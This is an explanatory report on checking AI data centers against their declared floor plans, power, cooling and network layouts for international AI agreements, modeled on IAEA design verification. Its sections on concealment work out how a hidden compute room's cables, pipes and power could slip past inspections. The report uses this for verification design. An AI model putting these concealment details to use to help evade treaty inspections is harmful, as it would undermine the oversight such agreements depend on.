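# Verifying AI data halls against their declared layouts

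## What a data hall is and why its layout would be declared

In design information verification (DIV), an outside body inspects a facility and compares it with the drawings and descriptions its operator has submitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely uses DIV to check that civil nuclear plants have no undeclared rooms or pipes. A similar check for AI data centers is still a proposal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors look for hidden rooms where an operator could keep undeclared computers.

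The natural unit for such a check is the data hall, a room or building section that holds rows of computing racks with their power, cooling and network connections. One site may have many halls. The Ajman Data Center in the United Arab Emirates, one of two sites examined in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, is to have 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each.

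### Inside one hall

A rack is a metal cabinet a little over two meters tall, with a footprint of about half a square meter. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an introduction by the research group Epoch AI, describes NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator) and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW). A rack in a data center that does no AI work typically draws about 10 kW.

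Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)*, an engineering template from a maker of electrical equipment, puts three clusters of 1,152 GPUs in a single room. At 72 GPUs per rack, that makes 48 racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an account of the company's data center near Atlanta, gives about 140 kW per rack and 1,360 kW per row. At 140 kW each, the 48 racks would draw about 6.7 MW, and the rest of the 7.5 MW could feed other equipment. Network switches, storage and the computers that manage the cluster all need racks too. ITdaily's *Schneider Electric showcases reference blueprints for Vera Rubin AI racks* describes a layout, presented in 2026, in which groups of GPU racks share a central set of racks for this equipment. So only some of the racks in an AI hall hold accelerators, and the power needed by those that do is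 rising. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the company's Rubin generation allows about 225 kW per rack.

Electricity comes to the site from the grid, on-site generators, or both. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage, and overhead or buried cables carry the power to the building. Switchgear and distribution panels then split it into the circuits that end at the racks. Many designs, such as Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100*, add standby generators and an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that covers short outages. Microsoft left out both for the GPUs at Atlanta, along with the second power cord that racks often have, because it could buy highly reliable grid power there. Because power systems differ in these ways, an inspector would need the drawings of the particular hall.

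Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, then passes its heat to a separate stream of water in coolant distribution units. Epoch AI reproduces a photograph of these units at the front of a server aisle in Google's data center in New Albany, Ohio. The water carries the heat out of the hall to chillers, which work like refrigerators. Some chillers release the heat through cooling towers that evaporate water, and others draw outside air over coils. Air also removes some of the heat inside the hall. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the earlier GB200 racks, for example, describes a combination of liquid and air cooling. A hall like this therefore has legitimate pipes, air ducts and power cables running through its walls.

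The network begins inside the rack, where short high-speed connections link the 72 GPUs. Cables then run from the racks to leaf switches, which each serve a group of machines, and from the leaf switches to spine switches, which join the groups. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a design for 8,192 GPUs with 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches. Copper cable between racks works up to about 3 meters, and optical cable extends the leaf layer to roughly 50 meters, so designers put racks that must work together close to each other. To bring them closer still, Microsoft stacked the racks on two floors in Wisconsin. Its *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes racks with network links to the racks above and below them, so cables must run through the floor.

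Other fiber leaves the building. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites with a dedicated optical network, so halls in different states can now work as parts of one machine. The company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a single year.

### Undeclared compute

In most proposals, rivals would open their data halls to foreign inspectors because they had agreed to limit AI development but did not trust each other to keep to the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would confine every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s to declared facilities open to inspection. Each state would file a register of these chips, with their locations, serial numbers and interconnections,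 and update it at least every 90 days. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the START I arms treaty of 1991, which included an agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons.

A register contains only what the declaring party (the state and the operator that submit the declaration) puts into it. The inspectorate (the international body or rival state that checks the declaration) could count every chip in every room it knows about and still miss a room that was left out of the register.

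Baker and colleagues divide undeclared computing into two kinds. One is undeclared use of known data centers. For example, an operator might report that a cluster answers customers' questions but also train a prohibited model on it. The other is hidden data centers, which might be underground or inside what looks like a factory. Baker and colleagues propose to detect undeclared use with network taps and power sensors attached to the declared chips. To find hidden data centers, they propose tracking chips from the factory onward, supplemented by satellite images and inspections of suspect sites.

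If a declared site contains a concealed room, the inspectorate knows about the site but not the cluster in the room. Baker and colleagues classify this case under undeclared clusters, separately from standalone facilities. It deserves the separate entry because much of the monitoring aimed at declared clusters or standalone facilities misses it. Sensors on declared chips don't detect chips in a room without sensors. Satellite searches fail because they look for equipment that a declared site is supposed to have and that a concealed room could share. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 MW, mainly by their large outdoor cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for finding data centers likewise relies on cooling equipment and backup generators.

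Analysts probably could not detect one extra hall by noticing that the cooling plant is too big for the declared halls. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. One hall at Ajman is 5 percent of the site's planned power. This suggests that an undeclared hall of that size would fall within the error of any such estimate.

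A cheat might avoid declared sites because inspectors visit them, their staff might talk, and a separate small building attracts no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s' worth of computing fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling outside. But a declared site already has heavy power, chilled water, fiber, a plausible reason for chip deliveries, and the technicians a large cluster constantly needs. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 GPUs suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Repair crews going in and out may need explaining at a disguised warehouse, but not at a declared data center.

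Chip tracking is the more serious objection, because a concealed room would stand empty and hardly matter if the inspectorate could account for every accelerator. Tracking that complete is some way off. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, of which analysts can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips would stay unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish which building it is in. As long as that many chips are unaccounted for, it is worth knowing whether declared buildings have places to hide them.

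The size of the room the inspectorate must be able to find depends on the rule. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a single NVL72 rack would be more than four times the limit, even if each of its newer chips counted as just one H100, so the room could be as small as a cupboard with a very large power supply. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. Two thousand GPUs would fill 28 racks and, at Microsoft's 140 kW per rack, draw about 3.9 MW, more than half the load of the Schneider Electric hall. A layout check that would have no hope of finding a single rack might do well at finding a room of that size.

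### What an operator could conceal

The obvious form of concealment is undeclared space, such as a room behind a false wall, a basement missing from the plans, or a declared storeroom with racks in it. Satellite images can show a hall's foundations during construction, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, but once the roof is on, it hides the internal layout. Inside, a data hall has many innocent penetrations, which are openings through walls, floors and ceilings for ducts, pipes and cables. An inspector who finds a hole in the floor of a two-story hall like Microsoft's needs a drawing to tell whether it is a discrepancy, meaning a difference between declaration and observation that nobody has yet explained.

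Racks in a secret room need electricity and cooling, so undeclared power or cooling equipment can reveal the room. Undeclared capacity can also matter when every room is on the plan. If a room is declared as holding ordinary storage servers at 10 kW per rack, but the cables feeding it can carry ten times that, the floor plan is accurate and the room could still house an AI cluster. Operators sometimes install more power equipment than they have permission for. Local permits for xAI's Colossus data center covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, and xAI began to remove the extra ones after public complaints. That case involved a local permit rather than an arms-control declaration, and the turbines stood outdoors, where an airplane could photograph them. An undeclared branch circuit inside a switch room would be much harder to spot.

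Undeclared connections are the least visible of the three, and they can undo an agreement even when there is no hidden room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a bandwidth limit under which a group of, say, 128 chips keeps its fast internal links but has a narrow connection to the outside. The group can still serve text to users, but it cannot efficiently share in a larger training run. One extra fiber to the next group defeats the limit. Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would have the verifier record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data center, to compare later with the operator's declared workloads. The recording is complete only if someone has established where every link leaves the building, and the proposal explicitly leaves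 the prevention of undeclared computing resources to others.

### The building, the chips and the computation

Confirming that a building matches its drawings does not establish that the operator is keeping the agreement, which also depends on how many chips the building holds and what those chips compute. DIV checks only whether the building matches its drawings, which is the subject here.

Verifying the number of chips requires an inventory, because a hall can match its drawings exactly while its register of chips is wrong. For instance, the operator may have replaced old servers with denser ones in the same racks. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to detect the removal of declared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection in general as deployable now, but labor-intensive and no substitute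 for continuous monitoring.

It is harder to establish what the chips compute, and researchers mostly approach this through measurements rather than the building's layout. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for recognizing training from a whole facility's power draw when the operator is trying to disguise it. Training alternates between bursts of calculation and pauses for communication about once a second, which leaves a narrow line in the power spectrum. Microsoft already damps these swings to protect the grid, using filler workloads, GPU power limits and on-site energy storage, so an honest operator's equipment might also blur the signal.

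Both kinds of check nonetheless depend on the layout. Inspectors count chips only in the rooms they know about, and a meter on a declared feed does not measure a feed that bypasses it.

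## How the IAEA checks a nuclear facility against its declared design

Design information verification (DIV) is one part of nuclear safeguards, the inspections that states without nuclear weapons accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to show that they are not turning civil uranium or plutonium into bombs. Much of the inspectors' work is counting and measuring the declared material and comparing the results with the operator's books. But the books can balance while the operator runs undeclared material through an extra pipe, or through a room missing from the plans. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019), a guide for plant designers, says that DIV contributes significantly to detecting such undeclared processing at declared facilities. A concealed room in a declared data center is a close parallel.

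Paragraph 48 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, allows the IAEA to send inspectors to a facility to verify the design information that the state has provided. *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (IAEA, 2014), a guide for states, contrasts this access with a routine inspection, in which inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and look at records. To verify design information, they may also need to enter storerooms, control rooms and other places that hold no nuclear material, and they cannot always tell the state beforehand exactly where they will want to go. The IAEA keeps this right until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned. An AI agreement would probably need a similar clause to let inspectors go beyond the declared racks.

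### The questionnaire and the desk review

The state describes each facility on a form called the Design Information Questionnaire. The operator supplies the answers, and the national nuclear authority submits them. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes the form and the steps that follow it. Many of those at the workshop, held at Idaho National Laboratory, had been IAEA inspectors. The questionnaire covers the facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the form and flow of the nuclear material inside, the accounting procedures, and the features that matter for seals and cameras. When something changes, the state sends a written addendum.

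A state gives the IAEA preliminary design information when it decides to build a facility, then adds plans, design drawings, process maps and equipment specifications while contractors are still preparing the site. The IAEA guide for designers advises marking which details are provisional, and the IAEA guide for states recommends recording the version number of every document. Otherwise, a wall may seem to be in the wrong place only because the inspector is using an old drawing.

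Inspectors then review the declaration at their desks, a step called design information examination (DIE). They check that it is correct, complete, consistent and on time, and compare it with other information the IAEA has, such as test data, photographs, magazine articles and marketing brochures. Brochures can help because an operator who understates a plant's capacity to the IAEA may have advertised the true figure to customers. Inspectors send their questions back through the national authority.

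The desk review of a complicated plant is a large job. At one unnamed plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, IAEA experts worked through the operator's documents and drew their own engineering and process diagrams. They then met the national authority, the operator and the process engineers, and invited the blending engineer to discuss blending. Such meetings probably make a false declaration harder to sustain, because several specialists have to give consistent answers about the same building.

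DIE begins long before the builders pour any concrete, so that inspectors can decide which features they need to see before construction hides them. They can also agree with the operator on where cameras and cable conduits will go, which avoids expensive alterations later.

### The plan and the equipment list

The IAEA official responsible for the plant, called the facility officer, uses the desk review to write a verification plan. The plan sets out what inspectors should do in each phase of the plant's life, from before construction to decommissioning. The activities come from a list of 16 codes in the IAEA's Safeguards Manual, and Durst and colleagues reproduce the list. Six of the codes concern the nuclear material, its measurement and its accounts. Several of the others would apply to a data hall with little change.

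| Code | What IAEA inspectors examine | Likely data hall counterpart (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| GD | Siting and general building design | Position and outer dimensions of the building |
| CD | Process and containment design | Rooms, walls and rack positions |
| UD | Utilities and support systems | Power and cooling |
| EE | Essential equipment | Equipment that sets the hall's capacity |
| CS | Integrity of containment, including penetrations | Openings for cables, pipes and ducts |
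| OS | Operational status, to detect undeclared operations | Whether a hall declared as idle is running |

Under code CS, inspectors review vents, pipes and ports because nuclear material could leave through any of them without passing a camera or a seal. In a data hall, they would be looking for a supply line to a hidden room, but the physical task would be much the same.

Code UD would change more for a data hall. The IAEA asks for floor layouts that show utilities as well as process areas, but the most sensitive parts of a nuclear plant are usually those that handle nuclear material. Power and cooling limit the number of chips in a data hall, so checking utilities would be one of the main parts of the inspection.

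During the desk review the IAEA also draws up an essential equipment list, which names the equipment, systems and structures that the plant needs for its declared function and capacity. It considers whether an item is essential to the main process, whether the manufacturer designed it specially for nuclear use, and how easily the operator could buy another. It also considers how hard the item would be to modify or reinstall, and how easily inspectors would notice if this happened. The state must tell the IAEA before it changes anything on the list. The list also determines when safeguards can end, because the IAEA treats the plant as capable of running until inspectors have verified that all the essential equipment is gone or inoperable.

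These criteria don't fit a data hall well. Transformers, pumps and network switches are ordinary commercial goods, and an operator could replace many of them without drawing attention. A list of them would probably go out of date faster than a list of custom-built reprocessing vessels.

### The site visit

The IAEA tells the state about a visit and its scope, and the inspectors meet the operator on the first day to go over the plan. They check the address and map, and may take satellite positioning coordinates or consult overhead images. They measure the outside of the building with tape measures and laser distance meters and compare it with the site plan. They often also compare the footprint with those of similar plants to estimate roughly how much the building could hold.

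Inspectors walk through the facility with detailed plans, checking that everything on the drawings exists and looking for anything that is not on them. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors pay closest attention to connecting hallways, doorways, pipe trenches, basements, mezzanines and upper decks, all of which could let an operator extend the process area without declaring it. The inspectors then check the number, size and arrangement of the main pieces of equipment. They may seal rooms that will later become inaccessible, and they can leave sensitive photographs at the plant under IAEA seals.

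The IAEA considers it impractical in most cases to verify the construction and operation of an entire facility, because of the staff it would need and the disruption to the operator. It expects to sample the less important structures and equipment at random and to choose a different subset of activities on each visit. The operator therefore can't be sure which minor rooms the inspectors will enter, but coverage builds up slowly. If inspectors picked a fifth of the minor rooms at random on each of five visits, regardless of where they had been before, the chance that they would enter any particular room at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. At one visit a year, which is typical for an operating plant, that would take five years.

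Another case in the IAEA guide for states, the expansion of a store for spent reactor fuel, shows how inspectors look for new openings in a building. The state sent drawings of the finished store, a timetable and the new capacity. The IAEA reviewed these and asked how it could verify that the builders had added no new openings. The operator put up a temporary wall between the old storage ponds and the construction work so that cameras could keep monitoring the fuel. At one point a crane next to the wall blocked the cameras' view, and inspectors had to check by eye that the routes by which fuel could leave had not changed, comparing the dimensions of the store with the design information. Once the new ponds were ready and the temporary wall was down, inspectors walked through the building and confirmed, largely by eye, that the new walls were intact and had no unexpected openings.

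### When something does not match

An inspector who finds a discrepancy has to follow it up. The IAEA gives the example of a flask, a heavy container for nuclear material, in an unexpected place. The inspector asks the operator or the national authority why it is there, preferably during the visit. If nobody can explain it then, the inspector reports it and the IAEA pursues it after the visit. One stated purpose of later visits is to resolve outstanding discrepancies.

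Most discrepancies in a large building are probably harmless. A contractor may have moved a duct, or someone may have forgotten to update a drawing. Inspectors need good answers to tell these from serious discrepancies, so the IAEA asks operators to have technical experts on hand who can explain what the inspectors see.

Inspectors do not always get satisfactory answers to their questions. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, can report a country to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the country has not diverted nuclear material. An inspectorate for data halls would need some equivalent, or an operator could leave awkward questions unanswered.

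### Rokkasho

The longest example in the report by Durst and colleagues is the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, whose design took about ten years to check. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium, and the IAEA takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. At the time of the report, Rokkasho was the only large commercial reprocessing plant entirely under IAEA safeguards.

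The plant's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, began talking to the IAEA in the late 1980s. In the mid-1990s inspectors started reviewing the drawings at the company's Tokyo office. The company kept the drawings and process diagrams there on a secured computer inside a protective enclosure, which the Japanese authorities and the IAEA both sealed. At this stage the inspectors mainly checked whether the design was consistent with the plant's declared function and capacity. They were already looking for routes someone could use to remove nuclear material, and for places to put cameras.

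In 1996 the work moved to the construction site. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels, and inspectors examined the depth of the excavations before the builders poured the basements, when a hidden extra level would have been easiest to notice. The inspectors came about every three months at first, then monthly once contractors began installing pipes and vessels. The company set up a team to coordinate with them and lent the IAEA an expert to work in Vienna at no cost. Durst and colleagues describe communication with the team as generally excellent.

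Until 2002 the inspectors used tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. These worked reasonably well while the job was to check walls, floors and large openings, but were much less suitable for cells packed with pipes. From about 2002 the inspectors had a laser scanner, developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recorded the visible surfaces of a room as a three-dimensional model. They could then scan the cell and take measurements from the model in their on-site office.

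Using the scanner created extra work for inspectors. Contractors were building around the clock, so scaffolding and tarpaulins were often in the way. In crowded cells, inspectors had to scan from several positions and merge the results, which was very difficult if nobody had recorded exactly where the scanner had stood. They also still had to compare the model with the electrical, mechanical, structural and piping drawings themselves. Many had never learned to read such drawings, because the IAEA had hired them as nuclear physicists or instrument specialists.

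Who could keep the scans was also an issue, because they were almost as detailed as photographs and captured the company's proprietary designs. The inspectors kept the drawings in locked cabinets under joint seal in their office at the plant, and did all the comparison work there. The operator and the Japanese authorities watched to make sure that no inspector took a hard disk of scans back to Vienna. Durst and colleagues suspect that worries about controlling this kind of data were one reason the IAEA did not use its scanners more widely.

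The arrangement at Rokkasho is a useful precedent for data halls because it allowed foreign inspectors to study a commercially sensitive building for years without taking the drawings home. It is weaker as evidence that DIV catches cheating. Japan was cooperative, and Durst and colleagues describe no trial in which someone hid a room or a pipe for the inspectors to find. Their account shows that inspectors can closely follow the construction of a very complicated building if the operator helps them, but it includes no estimate of how often they would catch an operator who was trying to deceive them.

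### Declarations, staff and instruments

The procedure starts from the questionnaire the state submits. If it is vague, inspectors have little to compare the building with, and an undeclared feature may not count as a discrepancy. Durst and colleagues made the quality of the questionnaire one of their main concerns. The United States had given the IAEA model answers for the main types of facility as examples for other countries, but by 2009 these were about thirty years old, and the equipment lists also needed updating.

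The IAEA was also short of scanners and inspectors trained to use them. In 2009 it had three laser scanners, all of the older model. One stayed permanently at Rokkasho, and inspectors did not take it even to the plutonium site at Tokai, also in Japan. About 40 of some 250 inspectors had learned to use the scanner, and perhaps 10 of those had since left. At the time, the agency was applying safeguards at 949 facilities and other locations. The 2014 guide for states still lists 3D scanners among the new types of instruments that new kinds of facilities may require.

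Most inspectors therefore relied on their eyes, hand tools and earlier photographs. Durst and colleagues point out that nobody checked the quality of these visual comparisons, so an inspector could miss a change in the piping without anyone knowing. The scanner also could not show what was inside poured concrete or soil. The workshop considered the need to detect concealed pipes and equipment "still largely unaddressed".

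Some of these shortages would have been cheap to fix. The workshop's recommendations for the following year included upgrading the scanners, buying three more, training inspectors to use them and to read blueprints, writing new model answers, and trying out software that detects changes between photographs. Their estimated costs add up to about $1.1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large AI data hall. A new inspectorate could hire electrical and construction engineers from the start. More money would do less to reduce the dependence on the declaration, because only the state and the operator can supply that information.

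### Iraq in 1991

The most damaging failure of the old safeguards system was in Iraq, largely outside the buildings that inspectors were checking. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material, chiefly at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the facilities were at sites Iraq had never declared, and others were at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

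Safeguards at the time focused on declared material at declared facilities. An inspector could compare a reactor building with its drawings, find no discrepancy and still learn nothing about the building next door, and better measuring instruments wouldn't have changed that. For data centers, this is a good reason to declare the whole site, including buildings that supposedly contain no computers, and to give inspectors access to all of it. Durst and colleagues similarly want inspectors at nuclear sites to look for undeclared buildings linked to the declared ones.

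Even a check of the whole site would have missed Iraq's facilities elsewhere. The IAEA has since gained other tools for finding such facilities. The most important is the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more locations, sometimes at two hours' notice or less. Many states have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

### How early must a state declare?

The discoveries in Iraq also led the IAEA to reconsider when it should hear about a new facility. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, which the IAEA negotiates with each state under INFCIRC/153, sets the deadline for design information. The original version let a state wait until 180 days before it first brought nuclear material into the plant. By then the builders would have finished most of the work, and inspectors could no longer look into open excavations or photograph the forms for the concrete.

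In 1992 the Board of Governors called on states to provide preliminary design information as soon as the decision is made to construct a facility, authorize its construction or modify it. Modified Code 3.1 puts this into the Subsidiary Arrangements. Durst and colleagues describe early notice as a requirement on all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, but the decision they quote uses the softer words "called upon". A state that has accepted the modified code has a much clearer obligation.

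Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, after the exposure of an enrichment plant it was building at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced that it was suspending the code and going back to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that Iran could not do this alone. Paragraph 39 of INFCIRC/153 supports the IAEA's position, since it provides for changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement between the Agency and the State".

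The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Construction was well under way, but Iran had not yet brought in any nuclear material. The declaration was early under Iran's reading of the rules but years late under the IAEA's. Iran agreed to apply the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

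On June 12, 2025, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a confidential IAEA report of November 13, 2026 stated that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran still had not allowed inspectors to visit the plant or see its design plans. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets of the bombing.

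The dispute has therefore moved from deadlines to the more basic question of access. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law of July 2025. In Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei blames the attacks and rules out any improvement while the situation lasts. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. But according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran has told the IAEA that talks on resuming wider inspections cannot go ahead under threat of further strikes. Iran also says it is committed to resuming its obligations in full once conditions allow.

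Iran has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and has asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Iran may have other motives, but other countries could share its concern, because drawings that help an inspector find a hidden room could also help an enemy choose where to bomb. A government asked to declare the floor plans and power supply of its most valuable data halls would have the same worry.

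## What a data hall's declaration would contain and who would hold it

The IAEA uses a separate Design Information Questionnaire for each main type of nuclear facility, and an inspectorate for data halls would have to write its own. The 30-question form for uranium enrichment plants, *Isotopic Enrichment Plants*, is a useful starting point. The operator gives the plant's purpose, status, construction dates and working hours, and attaches layout drawings and maps that show the perimeter, roads and neighboring buildings. For design capacity, the operator enters how much enrichment the plant can do in a year and how much power it uses. Inspectors also use the form as a checklist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which collects the form from American operators, estimates that each response takes 360 hours, or nine weeks' work for one person.

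A data hall is more like a warehouse than an enrichment plant in that its valuable contents are separate objects that people can count. Several questions in the *Separate Storage Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), a form from the UK's nuclear regulator, the ONR, would therefore apply to data halls with little change. On the form, the operator describes the types of item in the store, how staff identify and position them, how often shipments arrive, and which routes and equipment staff use to move the items.

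The question about routes would be useful because a rack of NVIDIA's newest type weighs about 1.8 tonnes, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), and the building has to be ready for the load. If a declared storeroom for spare cables has a reinforced floor and a wide, level path from the loading dock, an inspector has a reason to ask why.

The nearest proposal for AI is the "Hardware Inventory Report" in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which is modeled on the itemized list of nuclear material that each facility sends to the IAEA. An AI developer or data center operator would list its chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling systems, and file the list confidentially with a central authority. Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now, because no authority has the power to demand such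 a report, and rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by developers as medium.

A layout declaration would face the same obstacle, and operators would probably resist it more, since drawings reveal more than a parts list. But an operator could voluntarily fill in a questionnaire as a trial, without waiting for a treaty. The two documents would also serve different purposes. An inspector with only the inventory report might know that a hall has 12 cooling units, but not which rooms they cool or what is behind the back wall.

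### An example hall

Suppose a hall is 100 m long and 60 m wide and contains 150 accelerator racks. Each rack holds 72 accelerators and draws 130 kW, so the hall has 10,800 accelerators and the racks draw 19.5 MW. For simplicity, the example leaves out cooling equipment and the racks for storage and networking, which would draw more power. With about ten racks to a row, as at Microsoft's Atlanta site, there would be 15 rows. The racks would cover less than 2 percent of the hall's 6,000 square meters. A denser hall would leave less space for a false wall.

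The rack figures suit NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 generation, for which Microsoft gives about 140 kW per rack, but they are already slightly old. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that racks of the next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026. Each rack still has 72 accelerators, four in each of 18 computing nodes (ServerNews, *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт*, 2026), but NVIDIA's reference design allows about 225 kW per rack. At that rate, 150 racks would need almost 34 MW, and a supply of 19.5 MW would support only 86 racks with 6,192 accelerators.

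An operator who refitted the hall this way would have 43 percent fewer accelerators but could do far more work with them. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that, in NVIDIA's measurements, the new racks running AI agents had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks. *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also promotes software that fits more computing into a fixed power budget. Declared megawatts are therefore a poor guide to computing power unless the operator also names the rack model.

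A concealed room in the same hall with 2,000 accelerators, the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues, would contain 28 racks and draw about 3.6 MW. At 3 square meters per rack, including its share of the aisle, the room would take up 84 square meters. It would occupy only 1.4 percent of the hall's floor but draw the equivalent of 19 percent of the hall's declared power. A cheat would find it fairly easy to make space for the room and much harder to explain its electricity and cooling, so the declaration should cover electricity and cooling in the most detail.

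### What the operator would declare

The first part of the form, on site and purpose, could closely follow the IAEA's. It would list the owner, the operator and the dates, and include a map of every building on the site with a stated use for every room. Operators already have most of this information in land surveys, building permits and grid connection agreements. Local governments and electricity companies keep copies of these documents, which could expose a false declaration.

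Floor plans would have to show every level, including the roof, basements, and the gaps above false ceilings and under raised floors. ODNI's *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist V1.5*, the form that US agencies complete for rooms where staff handle classified intelligence, is a good model. It covers how the walls are built, whether they run from the true floor to the true ceiling, and how far each false surface is from the true one. The agency also marks every ventilation duct that crosses the perimeter, with its size, on a separate floor plan.

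Ducts larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimeters) need an entry on how bars, grilles or baffles protect them. That threshold makes sense for stopping people from crawling through, but the power and cooling for a hidden computer room can pass through smaller openings. A single cable about 7 cm thick can carry 3.6 MW at 11,000 volts, a current of about 190 amperes. If cooling water warms by 10°C and flows at 2.5 meters per second, a pipe 21 cm across can remove the heat, with another of the same size for the return flow. The cable and each pipe would fit through separate openings smaller than 96 square inches. The plan for a data hall should therefore include ducts, pipes and cables of any size.

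The plans would come from the building information model, a three-dimensional computer model in which architects and engineers combine their designs, and from the as-built drawings, on which contractors mark what they changed during construction. Some operators may also have laser scans, which Durst and colleagues noted in 2009 that construction firms were increasingly using to check their finished work. Scans would be better because they record the actual position of a wall, while a drawing may show only where someone meant to put it.

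The single-line diagram would show each circuit from the grid connection or generator to the racks, with the voltage and rating of every transformer, panel and breaker. The enrichment form has a single entry for power use, which would be much too coarse for a data hall. Electricians need the diagram to switch off the right circuit before they work on it, so operators have a strong reason to keep it correct. They also have to update it as equipment changes. TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026) reports that NVIDIA planned to offer a separate 800-volt power rack as an option for Vera Rubin. A hall with this option would have cabinets containing only power equipment among its computing racks, and the floor plan and the diagram would need to label them the same way.

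For cooling, the operator would submit a schematic of the chillers, pumps, coolant distribution units and pipes, with the capacity of each unit. Piping drawings and the engineers' test reports from when the building opened would provide most of this information. The schematic should identify spare units and show where their pipes go, because spare capacity could cool undeclared racks. ServerNews reports that Supermicro ships its Vera Rubin racks with a 1.8 MW coolant distribution unit. Eleven units of that size could cool the whole example hall if liquid carried away all the heat. A twelfth would be a sensible spare, but it could also cool 13 undeclared racks.

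The network topology would list every switch, every cable between racks with the port at each end, and every fiber that leaves the hall. Operators usually keep this information in a cabling database. They can partly check it with software, since many switches can identify the device at the other end of a cable.

Cryptography might eventually handle more of this verification. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) explains that some processors and network chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Aarne proposes extending such proofs to a whole data center and combining them with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. Much of the technology exists, but there are no precise standards for an agreement to cite. Such a system could confirm part of the declared topology without an inspector tracing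 cables, but it would not reveal a server that the operator had never enrolled.

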